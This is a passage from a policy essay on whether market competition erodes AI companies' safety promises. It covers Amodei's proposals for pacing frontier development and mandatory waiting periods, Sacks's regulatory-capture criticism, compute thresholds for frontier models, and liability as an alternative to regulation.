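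Changes over time suggest, but do not prove, that competition weakens safety promises. Market concentration, measured by the HHI for developers' use of AI models, more than halved in three years. In roughly the same period, OpenAI made its promises conditional and Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause. But the models also became far more capable, which raised the cost of safeguards and delays. That could have led the companies to loosen their promises even if the market had stayed as concentrated.

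An index based on each company's current commitments could give a company a higher score for promising less, since a company that no longer promises to pause can't break that promise. Using one fixed list of commitments for every company would avoid this, but would lower a company's score for not doing things it had never agreed to do. Either index would have to rely heavily on what companies publish, and METR's review found that Anthropic's public report left out evidence of weaker monitoring. Even a reliable correlation between popularity and keeping promises would not show which came first, since a company may be popular because it keeps its promises.

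### Common rules or a barrier to entry

By late 2026, the leading AI companies were asking for limits on themselves. On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should improve their models more slowly, and warned that commercial incentives could drive "a race to the bottom". Within nine hours, the four biggest AI developers had endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). On 29 September, six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and oversight by their boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

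Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside each frontier company with roughly the same access as employees. The government could block training or releases that posed an unacceptable risk. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. On the same day, OpenAI's leaders called for shared limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to humans. But two days later, VandeHei and Allen (2026) observed in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that the September appeal had so far led to no new laws or real enforcement.

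Several of the proposals would strengthen the companies' reputational incentives where they are weak. Evaluators with good access would make broken promises easier to discover. The waiting period would reduce what a company gains by breaking one. Suppose safety tests on a new model take six weeks. Without a rule, a company that skips them can start using the model to develop its successor six weeks before a rival that runs them. If both must wait 60 days, skipping the tests saves money but no research time.

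Kranton argued that an industry association has to limit competition as well as expose members who cheat. Amodei's plan would do both. The wait in the plan would keep companies from getting ahead by working faster, much like the guild rules against working after nightfall. The companies could not easily agree to such a limit among themselves. Amodei acknowledges that some kinds of coordination are legally difficult and need government support, and American courts have already rejected engineers' claim that a ban on competitive bidding kept buildings safe.

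David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the companies would use regulation to protect themselves from competitors. He argued that its requirements are fixed costs, which a large laboratory can absorb but the makers of many small, specialised models can't. If compliance cost $20 million a year, Anthropic would spend about 0.03 percent of its $65 billion revenue on it, while a startup with $10 million in revenue would have to spend twice that revenue.

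Amodei had already answered this charge in August. Kahn quotes him as saying that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow frontier companies and give smaller ones an advantage. Many of the rules Anthropic has supported apply only to the most advanced models, or exempt companies whose revenue or training spending falls below a threshold.

The dispute is then about where to set the threshold and whether it should change over time. In October, Sacks objected to a draft bill that would treat a model as frontier if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. He said Anthropic had written the bill and warned that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). A rough calculation supports his warning. If a chip performs 400 trillion useful calculations a second and costs $2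 an hour to rent, 10²⁵ calculations take about 7 million hours and cost about $14 million. A well-funded startup can afford that today, and the price will fall as chips improve. A threshold that rose over time, or one based on revenue, would avoid the problem. However, VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially those that people can download and modify, so either change could exempt some of the models that worry them.

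Even a rule that spared every startup could benefit the leader, because if all the frontier companies slow down together, whoever is ahead is more likely to stay ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei made his first appeal. Amodei himself says one advantage of coordination is that companies could do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". But the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind also supported the idea, and they had less reason to preserve Anthropic's lead. All of them might still benefit from slowing down. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, attributes the appeals to business considerations, noting that spending billions on a race for the biggest models may not be the best sales pitch. A slower race would let every company spend less on computing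 and keep more profit. By Kranton's logic, that extra profit could make them more careful, but customers would have to wait longer for better models.

Acting alone, Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by six weeks and said it would try a 14-day wait before using new models for research. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates how long such measures would delay the full automation of AI research. A legally required wait of 60 to 90 days would add about two months, and a 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept it up, about two weeks. The six-week training delay would hold back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continued. These estimates have wide margins of error, but they suggest that the training delay shortened Anthropic's lead by less than six weeks, so it is modest evidence that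 the company is willing to sacrifice business for safety. A company preparing to sell shares to the public may also benefit from looking careful.

In September, Sacks argued that AI companies should instead face lawsuits over harmful products, without any system of government approval (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Unlike the loss of customers, liability makes a company pay for harm to people who never bought its products. A court can also order the company to hand over internal records, so people may learn after an accident that it skipped a test. Amodei wants to keep liability for companies that fail to take reasonable care but thinks it is not enough without regulation, and Mowshowitz agrees. To win a lawsuit, a victim must trace the harm to a particular company, and the victim can't recover more than that company is worth.
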